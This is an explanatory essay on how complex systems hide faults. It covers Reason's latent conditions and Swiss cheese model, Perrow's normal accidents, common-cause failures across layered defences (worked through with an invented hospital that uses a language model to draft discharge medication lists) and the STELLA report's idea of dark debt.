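# Latent conditions and dark debt: how complex systems hide faults, and what this explains about AI

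## What a hidden fault is and how it is triggered

A hidden fault is a weakness that exists in a system before an accident, contributes to the accident, and goes unrecognised until then. Investigators have found such faults behind accidents in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and medicine, and software engineers find them behind outages. Often the weakness is years old, and the people who created it did not know it was there. Safety science studies how accidents happen and how organisations prevent them. Resilience engineering, a younger field, studies how people keep complicated systems working under strain. Researchers in both fields have tried to explain how a serious fault can stay unseen when nobody conceals it.

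### An invented hospital

The hospital in this example is invented, to keep the system simple. When a patient is ready to leave, a language model (a program that has learned to write from a great deal of text) drafts a list of the medicines the patient should take at home. A rule-based program then checks every pair of drugs on the draft against a table of dangerous combinations. Next, a pharmacist reviews the list, and a nurse goes through it with the patient.

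| Part | What it does | Where a fault could lie |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Writes the draft | The supplier replaces the version, and the new one reads an abbreviation differently |
| Prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | The hospital wrote it for adult wards and now uses it for children too |
| Retrieved records | Supply the model with entries from the patient's file | The retrieval program fetches too few entries, or old ones |
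| Interaction check | Compares the drugs on the list in pairs | The table is out of date, and no pair contains a drug that is missing from the list |
| Pharmacist | Reviews the list | The pharmacist's screen shows the same retrieved entries that the model received |
| Nurse | Explains the list to the patient | The nurse assumes that the pharmacist has read the whole file |
| Managers | Decide on staffing, purchases and updates | They shorten the pharmacist's review because the drafts have been good |

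Suppose the retrieval program fetches the latest fifty entries in a patient's file. The engineer who chose this limit thought it was generous because a typical stay produces about thirty entries.

### From dormant fault to failure

Dependability engineering distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech treats as near synonyms. The definitions used here come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that set out to record a minimum consensus among specialists. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. It is active while it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time. A dormant fault becomes active only when some input or event,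 called the trigger, activates it.

A patient at the invented hospital stays for three weeks. On the first day, a doctor pauses her blood thinner before an operation and notes that she should restart it when she goes home. By the time she leaves, her file holds ninety entries, but the program fetches only the latest fifty. That limit was harmless through thousands of shorter stays, and now it becomes an active fault. The error is that the text reaching the model lacks the doctor's note. The model then writes a tidy list without the blood thinner, and the hospital's failure occurs when the patient goes home with that list.

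The model in this story has no defect; it accurately summarised the incomplete file it received. Avižienis and colleagues use the same three terms to describe how a problem passes between components. When an error in component A affects the service A delivers to component B, A has failed, and that failure is a fault for B. The chain then starts again inside B. A defect can therefore cause damage several components away, and whoever inspects only the component that misbehaved will find nothing wrong with it.

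The chain can also stop partway, because a program may overwrite an error before using it, or some redundancy in the system may absorb it. If the pharmacist happens to remember the patient and asks about the blood thinner, the hospital has had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The limit of fifty is still in the program, though, and with the next short stay it is dormant again. Most internal faults alternate between dormant and active, according to Avižienis and colleagues, which is one reason testing misses them. They distinguish "solid" faults, which an engineer can activate at will, from "elusive" ones, which depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Most of the faults left in large, complex software after development are elusive. The fifty-entry limit would count as solid, since any test with a long stay would expose it, but someone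 has to think of running that test.

One qualification in the definition of a fault deserves attention. Avižienis and colleagues write of the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so a person has to make a judgement before anything counts as a fault, and the judgement may come late. The engineer set the limit on purpose, perhaps to keep the prompts short and cheap. The taxonomy has a class for this, deliberate faults without malice, which usually result from trade-offs. People often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. (Logic bombs and trapdoors, which somebody plants in order to do harm, belong to a separate class and raise different questions.)

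### Active failures, latent conditions and layers of defence

"Fault" is too narrow a term for accidents in organisations, because a staffing plan can contribute to an accident without being a defect in any machine. The psychologist James Reason supplied the usual terms, "active failure" and "latent condition". An active failure is an error or breakdown at the point of operation, with an immediate effect. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) gives the example of the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness created earlier, often in design or management, that does no harm until other events combine with it. Understaffing can be a latent condition, as can an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason adds that the decision behind a latent condition need not be a mistake. In the invented hospital, the fifty-entry limit is a dormant fault in the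 code, while the managers' decision to shorten the pharmacist's review is a latent condition, though arguably a reasonable decision on the evidence they had.

Layers of defence stand between a hazard and its victim, each meant to stop the hazard if the earlier ones fail. They include backup equipment, alarms, training, work rules and checks by colleagues. The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that these layers mostly work, so a catastrophe requires several small failures, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. He also argues that complex systems always run with several flaws, which people regard as minor because none is enough to cause harm alone.

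Good defences therefore also hide faults. Avižienis and colleagues note that in a redundant computer, one unit can silently take over from another until no spare is left. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a slower version in anaesthesia. An automatic device compensates for a growing disturbance, so the readings drift only slightly until the device reaches the end of its capacity and the patient's state collapses. Staff who missed the drift may believe that the trouble began with the collapse.

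Woods and colleagues retell an aviation incident that arose from ordinary conditions. In May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil pressure in all three engines. Two stopped in flight, and the third failed at about the time the crew landed safely. The master chip detector on every engine was missing its O-rings, small seals that prevent oil leaks. The two mechanics who replaced the detectors had always taken them from their foreman's cabinet, with new O-rings already attached. The work card told them to install new seals and initial the step, and they initialled it because someone else had already fitted the seals. The night before the flight the cabinet was empty, so the mechanics got detectors from the stockroom. These had no O-rings, but they came in sealed packages tagged as serviceable, and the mechanics fitted them by feel in poor light. The last check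 was to run the engines and look for leaks, but the card did not specify for how long, and the mechanics' usual run was too short to reveal the leaks.

The empty cabinet was the trigger. It activated long-standing weaknesses: a signature that no longer confirmed anything, stock parts without seals, and a leak test with no set duration. Larger disasters can have equally undramatic triggers. Woods and colleagues name the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, which activated the weakness of its booster seals. The L-1011 case also contains a common-cause failure, in which several layers of defence fail for the same reason. Three engines protect an aircraft against the loss of one, but the same mechanics had serviced all three in the same way on the same night. The only explanation the crew could think of was an electrical fault. The invented hospital has the same weakness,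 since the model and the pharmacist both depend on one retrieval program.

Most readers of the O-ring story will feel that the mechanics should have looked. That may be partly hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. An investigator who knows the outcome focuses on the missing seal and wonders how anyone overlooked it, but for the mechanics the seal was one of many details in a night's work, and it had always been in order. Cook regards the bias as the main obstacle to investigating accidents. It is a serious problem for hidden faults because people judge whether a fault could have been seen only after the event.

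The bias does not invalidate every complaint, however. Eastern had already had eight incidents with defective O-rings or badly installed chip detectors. The airline learned from other carriers that they used essentially the same procedure without the same trouble, and concluded that its mechanics were at fault. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, agreed. Both organisations had the evidence in front of them but interpreted it as a series of personal lapses.

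### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed that in some systems no amount of care can prevent every accident. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He called such accidents "normal" because the structure of the system makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

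His theory rests on two conditions, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned and unexpected ways, producing sequences of events that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest. The combination matters because complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling takes away the time they would need to work it out. Air traffic controllers loosen the coupling by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft well apart, so that they can correct a mistake before it spreads.

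Hospitals are both complex and tightly coupled, while other health-care organisations are complex but not tightly coupled, according to *Normal Accidents*, a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site. Coupling surely varies within a hospital. For example, staff can take an hour to recheck a discharge list, unless another patient needs the bed.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two conditions but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They think he was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity and sometimes causes the accident itself. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But designers can also remove a hazardous material or cut the links between parts.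 They can also limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause. Lifeboats, for example, can save passengers whatever sinks the ship. This objection seems sound against the claim of inevitability, but it largely doesn't affect Perrow's explanation of why such accidents are hard to foresee.

Perrow kept the category narrow. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but unexpected interactions defeat their efforts. He therefore excluded both Chernobyl and Fukushima. TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima plant, admitted in 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow judged that management failures caused that disaster, and that complexity and coupling contributed to it. Such a strict definition makes the theory difficult to test, because after almost any accident someone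 can argue that somebody did not try hard enough.

Perrow wrote about failures that interact, but Dulac and colleagues point out that components can also cause an accident while all of them are working. Three Google engineers, Klein, Barroso and Holtaus (2026), likewise write in *STPA for Software Workshop* that most of the software outages nobody is looking for come from complex interactions, even when everything works according to its specification.

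### Four answers

Four positions compete to explain how a serious fault stays unseen without a concealer:

- Reason's answer is that decisions far from the point of operation create latent conditions, which stay quiet until an active failure and a local trigger combine with them, but which people can find and remedy beforehand.
- The second answer, from a workshop of software specialists in 2017 whose report is SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, is dark debt: a vulnerability in the interactions of a complex system that nobody could have recognised when it arose and that an anomaly, some unexpected behaviour of the system, eventually reveals.
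- On the third view no fault need be hiding at all, because accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour (Nancy Leveson's model, STAMP) or from ordinary variations in work that combine (Erik Hollnagel's method, FRAM).
- The fourth answer is that somebody usually did know, and that the people with the power to act ignored the warning or explained it away.

The invented hospital's missing blood thinner could fit any of these accounts, depending on details that an investigator would have to establish. A review of the retrieval settings might have exposed the limit of fifty in an afternoon, as Reason would expect. It would look like dark debt if the limit and the pharmacist's screen had each seemed sensible to the team that built it, and the danger lay only in their sharing one source. An analyst using STAMP would ask who was responsible for making sure that a paused drug returned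 to the list, and might find that nobody was, even though every program and person did what the hospital had specified. And if a ward pharmacist had reported in the spring that early notes were missing from her screen, and had received no reply, then the fault had been visible to her for months.

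## Latent conditions as James Reason described them

James Reason, a psychologist, studied small everyday mistakes before he studied accidents. In the early 1970s, a howling cat distracted him while he was making tea, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the slip was not random, because making tea and feeding the cat were similar tasks and he was doing both at once. He began to keep a record of such errors. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces his work from these slips to the disasters of the 1980s. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) cites two British inquiries that influenced him, one into the capsize of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge and the other into the fire at King's Cross station in London. Both concluded that the people on the spot had inherited a defective system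 from designers and managers.

### From resident pathogens to Swiss cheese

In 1988 Reason borrowed an image from medicine. A body can carry "resident pathogens" for years without falling ill, until stress or a toxic substance combines with them. An organisation, he proposed, carries weaknesses in the same way. Larouzee and Le Coze list the five hypotheses he drew from the comparison:

1. The more pathogens a system contains, the more likely an accident becomes.
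2. The more complex the system, the more pathogens it can contain.
3. A simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable to pathogens than a complex system with good ones.
4. The higher people stand in an organisation, the more pathogens they can create.
5. People can detect pathogens before an accident, whereas active errors are hard to predict and often come to light only afterwards.

Decisions made at higher ranks can do more harm because they affect more people. A nurse at the invented hospital who misreads a list endangers one patient, while managers who shorten the pharmacist's review weaken the protection of every patient who goes home. Reason agreed with Perrow that complex, tightly coupled systems gather more weaknesses, but added that fewer weaknesses are enough to cause an accident in a simpler system because it has fewer defences.

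The metaphor lacked a description of the organisation that carried the pathogens. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer whom Reason had met at a conference in 1981, supplied one. In a pub one evening in 1987, Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason put holes in them. The planes stood for the five things any productive organisation needs: senior decision-makers, line managers, suitable conditions (such as trained staff and working equipment), the productive work itself, and defences. Nuclear engineers already placed safeguards one behind another, a practice they call defence in depth. Reason and Wreathall extended it to people and management.

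Reason redrew the model several times in the following years.

| Year | What the drawing shows | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Planes one behind another, from decision-makers to defences | The first published version |
| 1993 | A flat diagram of errors spreading through the organisation | A separate path from management decisions straight to the defences |
| 1995 | A vertical diagram with one pathway for human error and another for failed barriers | Arrows for feedback; Reason soon dropped this version |
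| 1997 | Hazards, defences and losses, with a triangle of causes that runs from unsafe acts to the organisation | The term "latent condition" |
| 2000 | Slices of cheese with holes, and an arrow passing through them | The cheese; the causes behind the holes are no longer in the drawing |

The change of term to "latent conditions" in 1997 was also Wreathall's idea. Reason had written of "latent errors" and "latent failures", but Wreathall pointed out that a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

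Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason used it in a 2000 article for doctors, who knew less about this kind of research than people in aviation or nuclear power. Each slice is a layer of defence, and each hole is a weakness in it. Reason wrote that these holes, unlike the holes in cheese, keep opening, closing and moving, and that a hazard reaches its victim only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

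### Why managers miss latent conditions and inspectors might not

The 1990 paper also explains how competent managers can overlook a weakness they created. Spending on production has fairly certain results and brings quick, clear feedback, while the feedback from spending on safety is intermittent, often deceptive, and may get attention only after an accident. At the invented hospital, the shorter review saves working hours, and the saving appears in the next month's accounts. It also slightly raises the chance of an accident, but there is nothing to report until one happens.

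Even when bad news reaches managers, it may not help. Reason wrote that managers often attribute a poor record to careless staff and reassure themselves by listing the safety devices and procedures they already have. Eastern Air Lines reacted in much this way to its earlier trouble with O-rings. This is the most useful part of Reason's account for explaining how faults can stay hidden without anyone concealing them.

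Reason argued that outsiders might be better at finding latent conditions, because they can look for a weakness without predicting which of a very large number of triggers it will combine with. When the Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, it was also trimmed nose-down because of an unusually high tide and a dock that did not suit the ship. Nobody could have put that combination on a checklist. But an inspector could have learned by asking that the crew was overworked and too small, and that managers were pressing it to keep a tight schedule.

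Reason described the difference in terms of types and tokens, a distinction that his colleague Patrick Hudson had first applied to accidents. Deficient training is a type, and the particular blunders it leads to are tokens, whose number has no practical limit. Better training prevents a whole class of blunders rather than one at a time. In his 2000 article, Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat individually or get rid of by draining the swamp.

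The hospital's fifty-entry limit is a good example of this argument. The trigger might be a three-week stay, a transfer from another hospital with a thick file, or a patient whose blood is tested every few hours. A safety officer could never list every such case, but the limit is one number in one program.

In 1990 Reason wrote that people can assess resident pathogens "given adequate access and system knowledge". In his 2000 article he left out that condition and wrote that latent conditions "can be identified and remedied before an adverse event occurs". The earlier wording seems better. To recognise the danger in the limit of fifty, a person would have to know about the limit and that the pharmacist's screen draws on the same program. In a real hospital, one department might know the first fact and another the second.

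Reason supported his emphasis on latent conditions with figures from the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing. Deficient procedures or documentation made up 43% of the human performance causes, by far the largest group. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of all root causes.

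That figure probably depends on how the analysts sorted their cases. Failure to follow procedures made up 16% of the human performance problems, or 8% of the total, and the analysts put lack of knowledge or training in a separate category. A stricter reader might attribute some of those cases to the operators too. More importantly, the analysts worked backwards from events that had already happened. Their figures are good evidence that most causes lie away from the controls, but they don't show that anyone could have found those causes beforehand.

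### Two routes to an accident

A latent condition can cause harm in two ways. It can create circumstances in which people make mistakes, such as fatigue, time pressure or inexperience, and an active failure then leads to the accident. It can also leave a lasting gap in the defences, such as a construction defect or a procedure that nobody can follow, in which case an accident can happen without any operator doing anything wrong.

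Reason gave the second route its own arrow in 1993, after studying many accident reports, including the one on Challenger. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) point out in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* that the shuttle's crew could have done nothing to prevent the explosion. Investigators traced the conditions behind it back nine years. Young and colleagues think investigators apply Reason's model too freely, but they accept that it fits many railway accidents, including the crash at Waterfall in Australia. The train had a deadman pedal, which is supposed to stop the train if the driver becomes incapacitated. The inquiry found that the weight of a driver's legs was enough to hold the pedal in place, so the train could keep going even if the driver was incapacitated. Some drivers, though not the one at Waterfall, had also been wedging the pedal with a flagpole, apparently because they found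 it a nuisance.

The missing blood thinner at the invented hospital is also an example of the second route. The pharmacist read everything on her screen and the nurse explained everything on the list, so an investigator who started by looking for the person who made an error would not find one.

### Four layers and one shared cause

In his 1990 paper, Reason wrote that the chance of one isolated act getting past every layer of defence in a highly protected system is "vanishingly small". A short calculation shows how much that chance depends on whether the layers fail for separate reasons.

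Take the hospital's four steps as four layers: the model's draft, the interaction check, the pharmacist's review and the nurse's conversation with the patient. Suppose each layer fails on one list in 100. Suppose also that the failures are independent, which means that a failure in one layer makes a failure in the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four fail on the same list is then

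0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. A hospital that sends home 20,000 patients a year could expect this to happen once in 5,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have one shared cause, the retrieval program that leaves out early entries. None of the four steps can catch such an omission, because none of them uses the full file. Each layer still fails on 100 of 10,000 lists, 95 from separate causes and five because of missing entries, but those five lists are the same for every layer. All four layers therefore fail together on about 5 lists in 10,000, which is 50,000 times the previous rate, and the hospital can expect ten such patients a year.

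The separate causes add almost nothing to the joint failure rate. On their own they would get past all four layers on about eight lists in a billion (0.0095 to the fourth power). If the hospital eliminated them all, the joint rate would still be 5 in 10,000. A fifth check that read the same shortened file would not lower that rate. Two independent layers would protect patients better than these four, because they would fail together on only one list in 10,000.

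The problem is also easy to miss. An auditor who tested each layer separately would find a failure rate of one in 100, with or without a shared cause. The difference appears only when someone counts the lists on which two layers failed together, which would be about one in 10,000 if the layers were independent and about six in 10,000 with the shared cause. Few organisations are likely to keep that count, since each department normally records its own mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the result would hold for a wide range of them. To bring the shared cause down to one failure in 100 million, the hospital would have to cut the shared portion from 5% to one in a million. Similar trouble can arise when several AI safeguards have the same weakness.

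This counts against Reason's 2000 picture much more than against his theory. His 1990 text describes single management decisions that weaken an organisation in many places, which is how faults in different layers come to share a cause. As Perneger (2005) observes in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the 2000 picture is a simplified version of the 1997 drawing. It leaves out the causal paths, so someone who knows only this picture sees separate slices whose holes happen to line up. Nancy Leveson, who dismisses the model as a new version of the falling dominoes of the 1930s, also objects that it treats the barriers as independent, which is a fair criticism of the picture.

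### How professionals read the picture

Some critics find Reason's model underspecified because it gives no rule for telling a slice from a hole in a real organisation. The limit of fifty could be a hole in the AI model's slice, the pharmacist's, or both. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, who write about patient safety, divide Reason's theory into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and organisational influences. An investigator can look for problems at each level, but still has to decide how a finding at one level led to a finding at another.

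Perneger tested whether people who use the picture agree about its meaning. In 2004 he handed out a questionnaire at a conference on health care quality in Amsterdam and also posted it online. It showed the slices, holes and arrow without labels and asked what each part stood for. He received 159 usable replies and analysed the 85 from people who said they knew the model "very" or "quite" well. Most of them worked in health policy or quality management, and they came from 31 countries. The table gives some of the answers that Perneger judged to fit the model.

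| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| A hole is a weakness in the defences | 64% |
| A hole is a latent error | 33% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to patient harm | 48% |
| Plugging a hole makes care safer | 89% |
| Adding a slice makes care safer | 32% |

On average, the respondents agreed with Perneger on 15.3 of 23 statements, compared with the 11.5 expected from guessing. Those who said they knew the model very well did no better than those who said they knew it quite well.

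The survey was small, the respondents had volunteered, and nobody had validated the questionnaire. People could also tick several answers, so some who chose "weakness in the defences" may have seen no need to tick "latent error" as well. Even so, only a third connected the holes with the idea Reason had drawn them to express. People evidently learn from the Swiss cheese model that safeguards have gaps, but it is less clear that they learn where the gaps come from.

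### Distant culprits

Young and colleagues have a different complaint, that the model has led investigators to conduct a "witch-hunt" for managers and regulators even when someone at the controls simply made a bad mistake. Their main example is a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Bangkok in September 1999, with no serious injuries reported. Just before touchdown, the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to abandon the landing and climb away. About four seconds later, the captain pulled back the thrust levers to land after all, without saying so or taking over the controls. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated using Reason's model and found deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues think it should have concentrated on why the captain acted as he did, perhaps out of fatigue or something close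 to panic.

They go too far when they say that the latent failures become irrelevant if we accept that the captain acted irrationally. The aircraft aquaplaned, and a crew better trained for wet runways might have handled the approach differently from the start. But they are right that every organisation has room for improvement. So an investigator who looks for deficiencies will always find some, whether or not those deficiencies contributed to the accident.

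Reason had come to share this worry. He wrote in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards remote causes, and at two conferences in 2003 he explained why. Remote factors have little specific connection with any one accident, he said, and system managers can seldom do anything about them. Investigators find more of them the longer an inquiry lasts. They are also as present in normal times as before an accident, so they can't be used to tell a system in danger from one that is running well.

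That last point is a problem for Reason's claim about detection. A safety officer at the invented hospital could easily list latent conditions, including tired staff, an old interaction table, the short review and the limit of fifty. Most hospitals could produce a similar list. The officer's list would include the fault that later harmed a patient, but the officer would have had no particular reason to repair that fault first. Reason still held in 1997 that removing latent conditions in advance was the best way to make a system safer, and Young and colleagues do not dispute this.

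### Can anything refute the model?

In 2006 Reason conceded that the Swiss cheese model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods". No crucial experiment could reject it, because an investigator can fit it to any outcome. After an accident, the investigator can call the failed safeguards slices and the reasons they failed holes. If one safeguard held, the event was a near miss. Reason added that he had never intended it to be a scientific model of the kind an experiment could reject.

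Larouzee and Le Coze accept the concession and defend the model as a tool. They reply that the critics target the 2000 drawing and neglect earlier versions, some of which answer the objections. The 1995 drawing included feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks, which makes it hard to dismiss the whole approach as a simple chain of events. They also defend the imprecision of the Swiss cheese model, because a regulator, an engineer and a nurse can all discuss the same drawing, and a more exact one might be of no use to any of them. They suggest that some of the criticism has commercial motives, since Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting firm, the model helped create a market for safety advice, and rivals had their own methods to sell.

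The remark about motives may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the critics are right. The appeal to earlier versions helps Reason's reputation more than it helps people who have seen only the Swiss cheese picture. Perneger's results make the shared language look less valuable, because two people can agree that "the holes lined up" and mean different things by it. The picture is still a considerable practical achievement, because it has led many organisations to look beyond the last person who touched the controls.

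Reason's concession left intact his claim that people can find latent conditions in advance. He had proposed a test for that claim in 1990, when he called the pathogen metaphor "far from being a workable theory". He wrote that the metaphor would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after a particular accident in a particular system. For it to have any value, researchers would need to find general indicators of a system's health, like blood pressure or a white cell count, and show that these were connected with accidents across many kinds of system. Reason worked on one attempt, a Shell-funded method called Tripod Delta. If inspectors rated many systems with such indicators, and those with bad ratings went on to have no more accidents than the others, his claim would be wrong.

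## Dark debt as the STELLA report described it

An inspector can find a latent condition only if it stays in place long enough, and many do not. In 1998, Cook argued that complex systems contain a mixture of latent failures that keeps changing as people adopt new technology, reorganise work and try to remove the failures. He thought cost was the main obstacle to removing them all, but added that people find it hard to see, before an accident, how a small flaw might contribute to one.

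Cook also argued that complex systems run in degraded mode. Some of their parts are always broken, but they still work because they have spare capacity and people keep them going. Reviews after an accident nearly always find earlier near misses. He considered it naive to conclude that staff should have recognised the danger, since they only ever work with degraded systems.

Repairs can make matters worse. Suppose the invented hospital responds to the missing blood thinner by adding a program that searches every file for paused drugs. The program needs access to the records, its own updates and somebody to read its alerts. It may well prevent the same accident, but Cook argues that such remedies usually add complexity and tighten coupling, which allows new latent failures.

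### Three anomalies from three companies

On 14 and 15 March 2017, about 20 software engineers and researchers met in New York to compare some of their own narrow escapes. They came from SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and David Woods's laboratory at Ohio State University. A snowstorm named Stella stranded the visitors, who continued informally for another day and named the workshop after the storm.

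Each company brought one anomaly of its choice. Its engineers had already reviewed the event, and in every case they had stopped or limited the damage before it became an outage. The other teams questioned them on the first day, and on the second day everyone looked for common themes. The published account does not link the anomalies to specific companies.

The first case began when engineers tried to build one new server for tests. The build failed because the company's software repository held a version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, that did not work with one of the new applications. So someone changed the instructions for building a server to fetch the newest version. Chef, the tool that carried out such instructions, applied them to the whole fleet by default. A routine process that checked for new instructions every ten minutes found the change and began to update several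 hundred servers, on which the new Apache failed to start.

Chef staggered its updates so that the servers would not all request them at once. As a result, the site slowed down gradually, and the engineers had to consider how many machines they could lose while they were still working out the problem. Some of their monitoring tools had also stopped, because they too needed Apache. Restarting the program worked, but clearing up all the effects took several hours. In the meantime, the site kept running on a handful of servers that still had the old version because their automatic updating was broken. If someone had repaired those updaters a week earlier, the site would probably have gone down completely.

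The engineers had believed that installing one server could not affect the others. If they had been right, the change would have been harmless. The anomaly occurred only because this belief combined with the contents of the software store and Chef's default setting.

In the Logstash case, a normally reliable system of several servers was extremely slow to start. Even a command to list the files in a folder took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual in the main server, the other servers or the network. They switched to a backup server, which seemed to help until it slowed down as well, and they began to prepare for a major outage. The cause lay in Logstash, a program further down the line that received log messages, the running record a computer keeps of its own activity. The trouble had spread in four steps:

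1. Logstash began to behave erratically and accepted messages from the main server only now and then.
2. The waiting messages filled the main server's network buffer, a small store for outgoing data.
3. The server's logging program could no longer pass its messages on and kept stalling.
4. A program called snoopy, which recorded every command that operators typed, tried to write each one to the log. The command hung until snoopy gave up.

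When the engineers shut Logstash down, the main server finished starting. They had considered a downstream cause only late in the search. Few people would expect a program that only receives records to hold up the machine that sends them. The stalled log would have done much less harm without snoopy, which the company had installed partly to meet audit rules and partly to help engineers reconstruct incidents.

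In the third case, Travis CI, a service that built and tested code for hundreds of teams, became unresponsive because a message queue hosted by an outside supplier was failing. The queue's console showed it as healthy at the time.

SNAFUcatchers found a "strange loop" in all three cases, meaning that a part of the system depended on the same function it provided. The Logstash engineers needed the logs to find out why logging had stalled, and each command they typed while investigating added to the load. The Travis CI team normally used Travis CI to change its own configuration, so it had to use another method. Such loops do no harm while everything works. At a different company, engineers updated the site as often as twenty times a day through an automated process. When maintenance on that process created a fault that could have blocked all updates, the company treated it as a worse emergency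 than a site outage, because it relied on quick updates to repair everything else.

In each anomaly, the vulnerabilities had been present for weeks or months before a minor event or nearly normal conditions triggered them. Queues and spare machines absorbed the first effects until their capacity ran out. The engineers were surprised every time and often said, "I didn't know that it worked this way."

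### Partial and ageing mental models

SNAFUcatchers explained the surprise with a drawing of a horizontal line, with people above it and the running software and hardware below. The line itself consists of screens, keyboards and other interfaces. The report calls it the line of representation, because nobody can directly see or touch what is below it. An engineer types a command, reads some text on a screen and infers what the machine must have done. To do this she relies on a mental model of the system, which is incomplete, wrong in places and goes out of date as her colleagues change the system. The Travis CI team saw reassuring output on its console while the queue below the line was broken.

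The report opens with what it calls Woods' theorem: as a system becomes more complex, any single agent's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. *Wood's theorem* (2019), a short blog post, dates the statement to 1988. The statement has no proof and no measure of complexity or accuracy, so it is not a theorem in the mathematical sense.

The software writer Adrian Colyer (2020) notes in *STELLA* that the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of components, which makes dark debt plausible. Ten components form 45 pairs, while twenty form 190. If each component is either working or stopped, ten components have about a thousand possible combined states and twenty have about a million. Two components that never exchange a message can still affect each other if they share storage or a network. Most of these combinations will never matter, but an engineer who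 has time to study only a few can't be sure which ones will.

A team can know more than any of its members, but it also loses knowledge. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of understanding of its software, which AI coding tools may speed up.

### Technical debt and dark debt

The word "debt" comes from an older metaphor, which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), an experience report on software for managing investments. He compared shipping a first version of a program to borrowing money. The team gets something working sooner, then pays interest in the form of slower work until it repays the loan by rewriting the code.

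Many programmers later used "technical debt" for any careless shortcut. In a video transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham objected that he had never favoured writing code poorly. He meant code that reflects what the team understands at the time, written cleanly enough that the team can revise it once it understands more. Programmers call this refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does for its users. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler (2019) illustrates the interest with a new feature that would take four days to add to well-organised code but six to add to the existing code. The interest is the extra two days.

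In 2017 the engineer John Allspaw asked whether a team can have technical debt without knowing it. He thought programmers had begun to use the term also for a liability that nobody can recognise when they write the code, and that this liability needed its own name. A workshop participant suggested "dark debt", by analogy with dark matter, which astronomers detect only through its gravitational effect on other matter. The table is based on SNAFUcatchers' comparison.

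| | Technical debt | Dark debt |
|---|---|---|
| Is it known when created? | Yes | No |
| Where is it? | In the code | Mainly in interactions between parts of the system |
| What does it cost? | Slower development | Anomalies, some of which become outages |
| How can engineers remove it? | By refactoring | By no specific method until an anomaly reveals it |

The first two rows overstate the contrast. Fowler had already argued in *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009) that technical debt can be inadvertent, and that even excellent teams inevitably take some on, because they often learn what the design should have been only after a year of work. Specialists in technical debt who met in November 2024 reached a similar view. Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues report in *Reframing Technical Debt* that much of the debt in old systems is hidden and undocumented, and that analysis of the source code can't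 uncover it. SNAFUcatchers' description of technical debt as known and visible holds only under a narrow definition that many in the field do not use.

Technical debt and dark debt differ more clearly in whom they affect. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) points out that technical debt is a problem only for a team that plans to change the affected software. A team with no such plans can leave an ugly but stable program alone for years. Dark debt can harm people who only use the system, even if no one edits the code again.

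The last row also marks a real difference, because refactoring by definition leaves a program's outward behaviour unchanged. An engineer at the invented hospital could rewrite the retrieval program to make it easier to read, and it would still fetch the latest fifty entries.

### No specific countermeasure

SNAFUcatchers wrote that no specific countermeasure works against dark debt, because it is invisible until an anomaly reveals it. In the report's account, the layers of defence that engineers build into software, such as automatic switching to spare machines and error-handling code, contain many small defects that look harmless and change as the system does. Some of these defects can combine dangerously, but examining each part separately doesn't show how. After the anomaly the connection looks obvious, which the report attributes mainly to hindsight bias.

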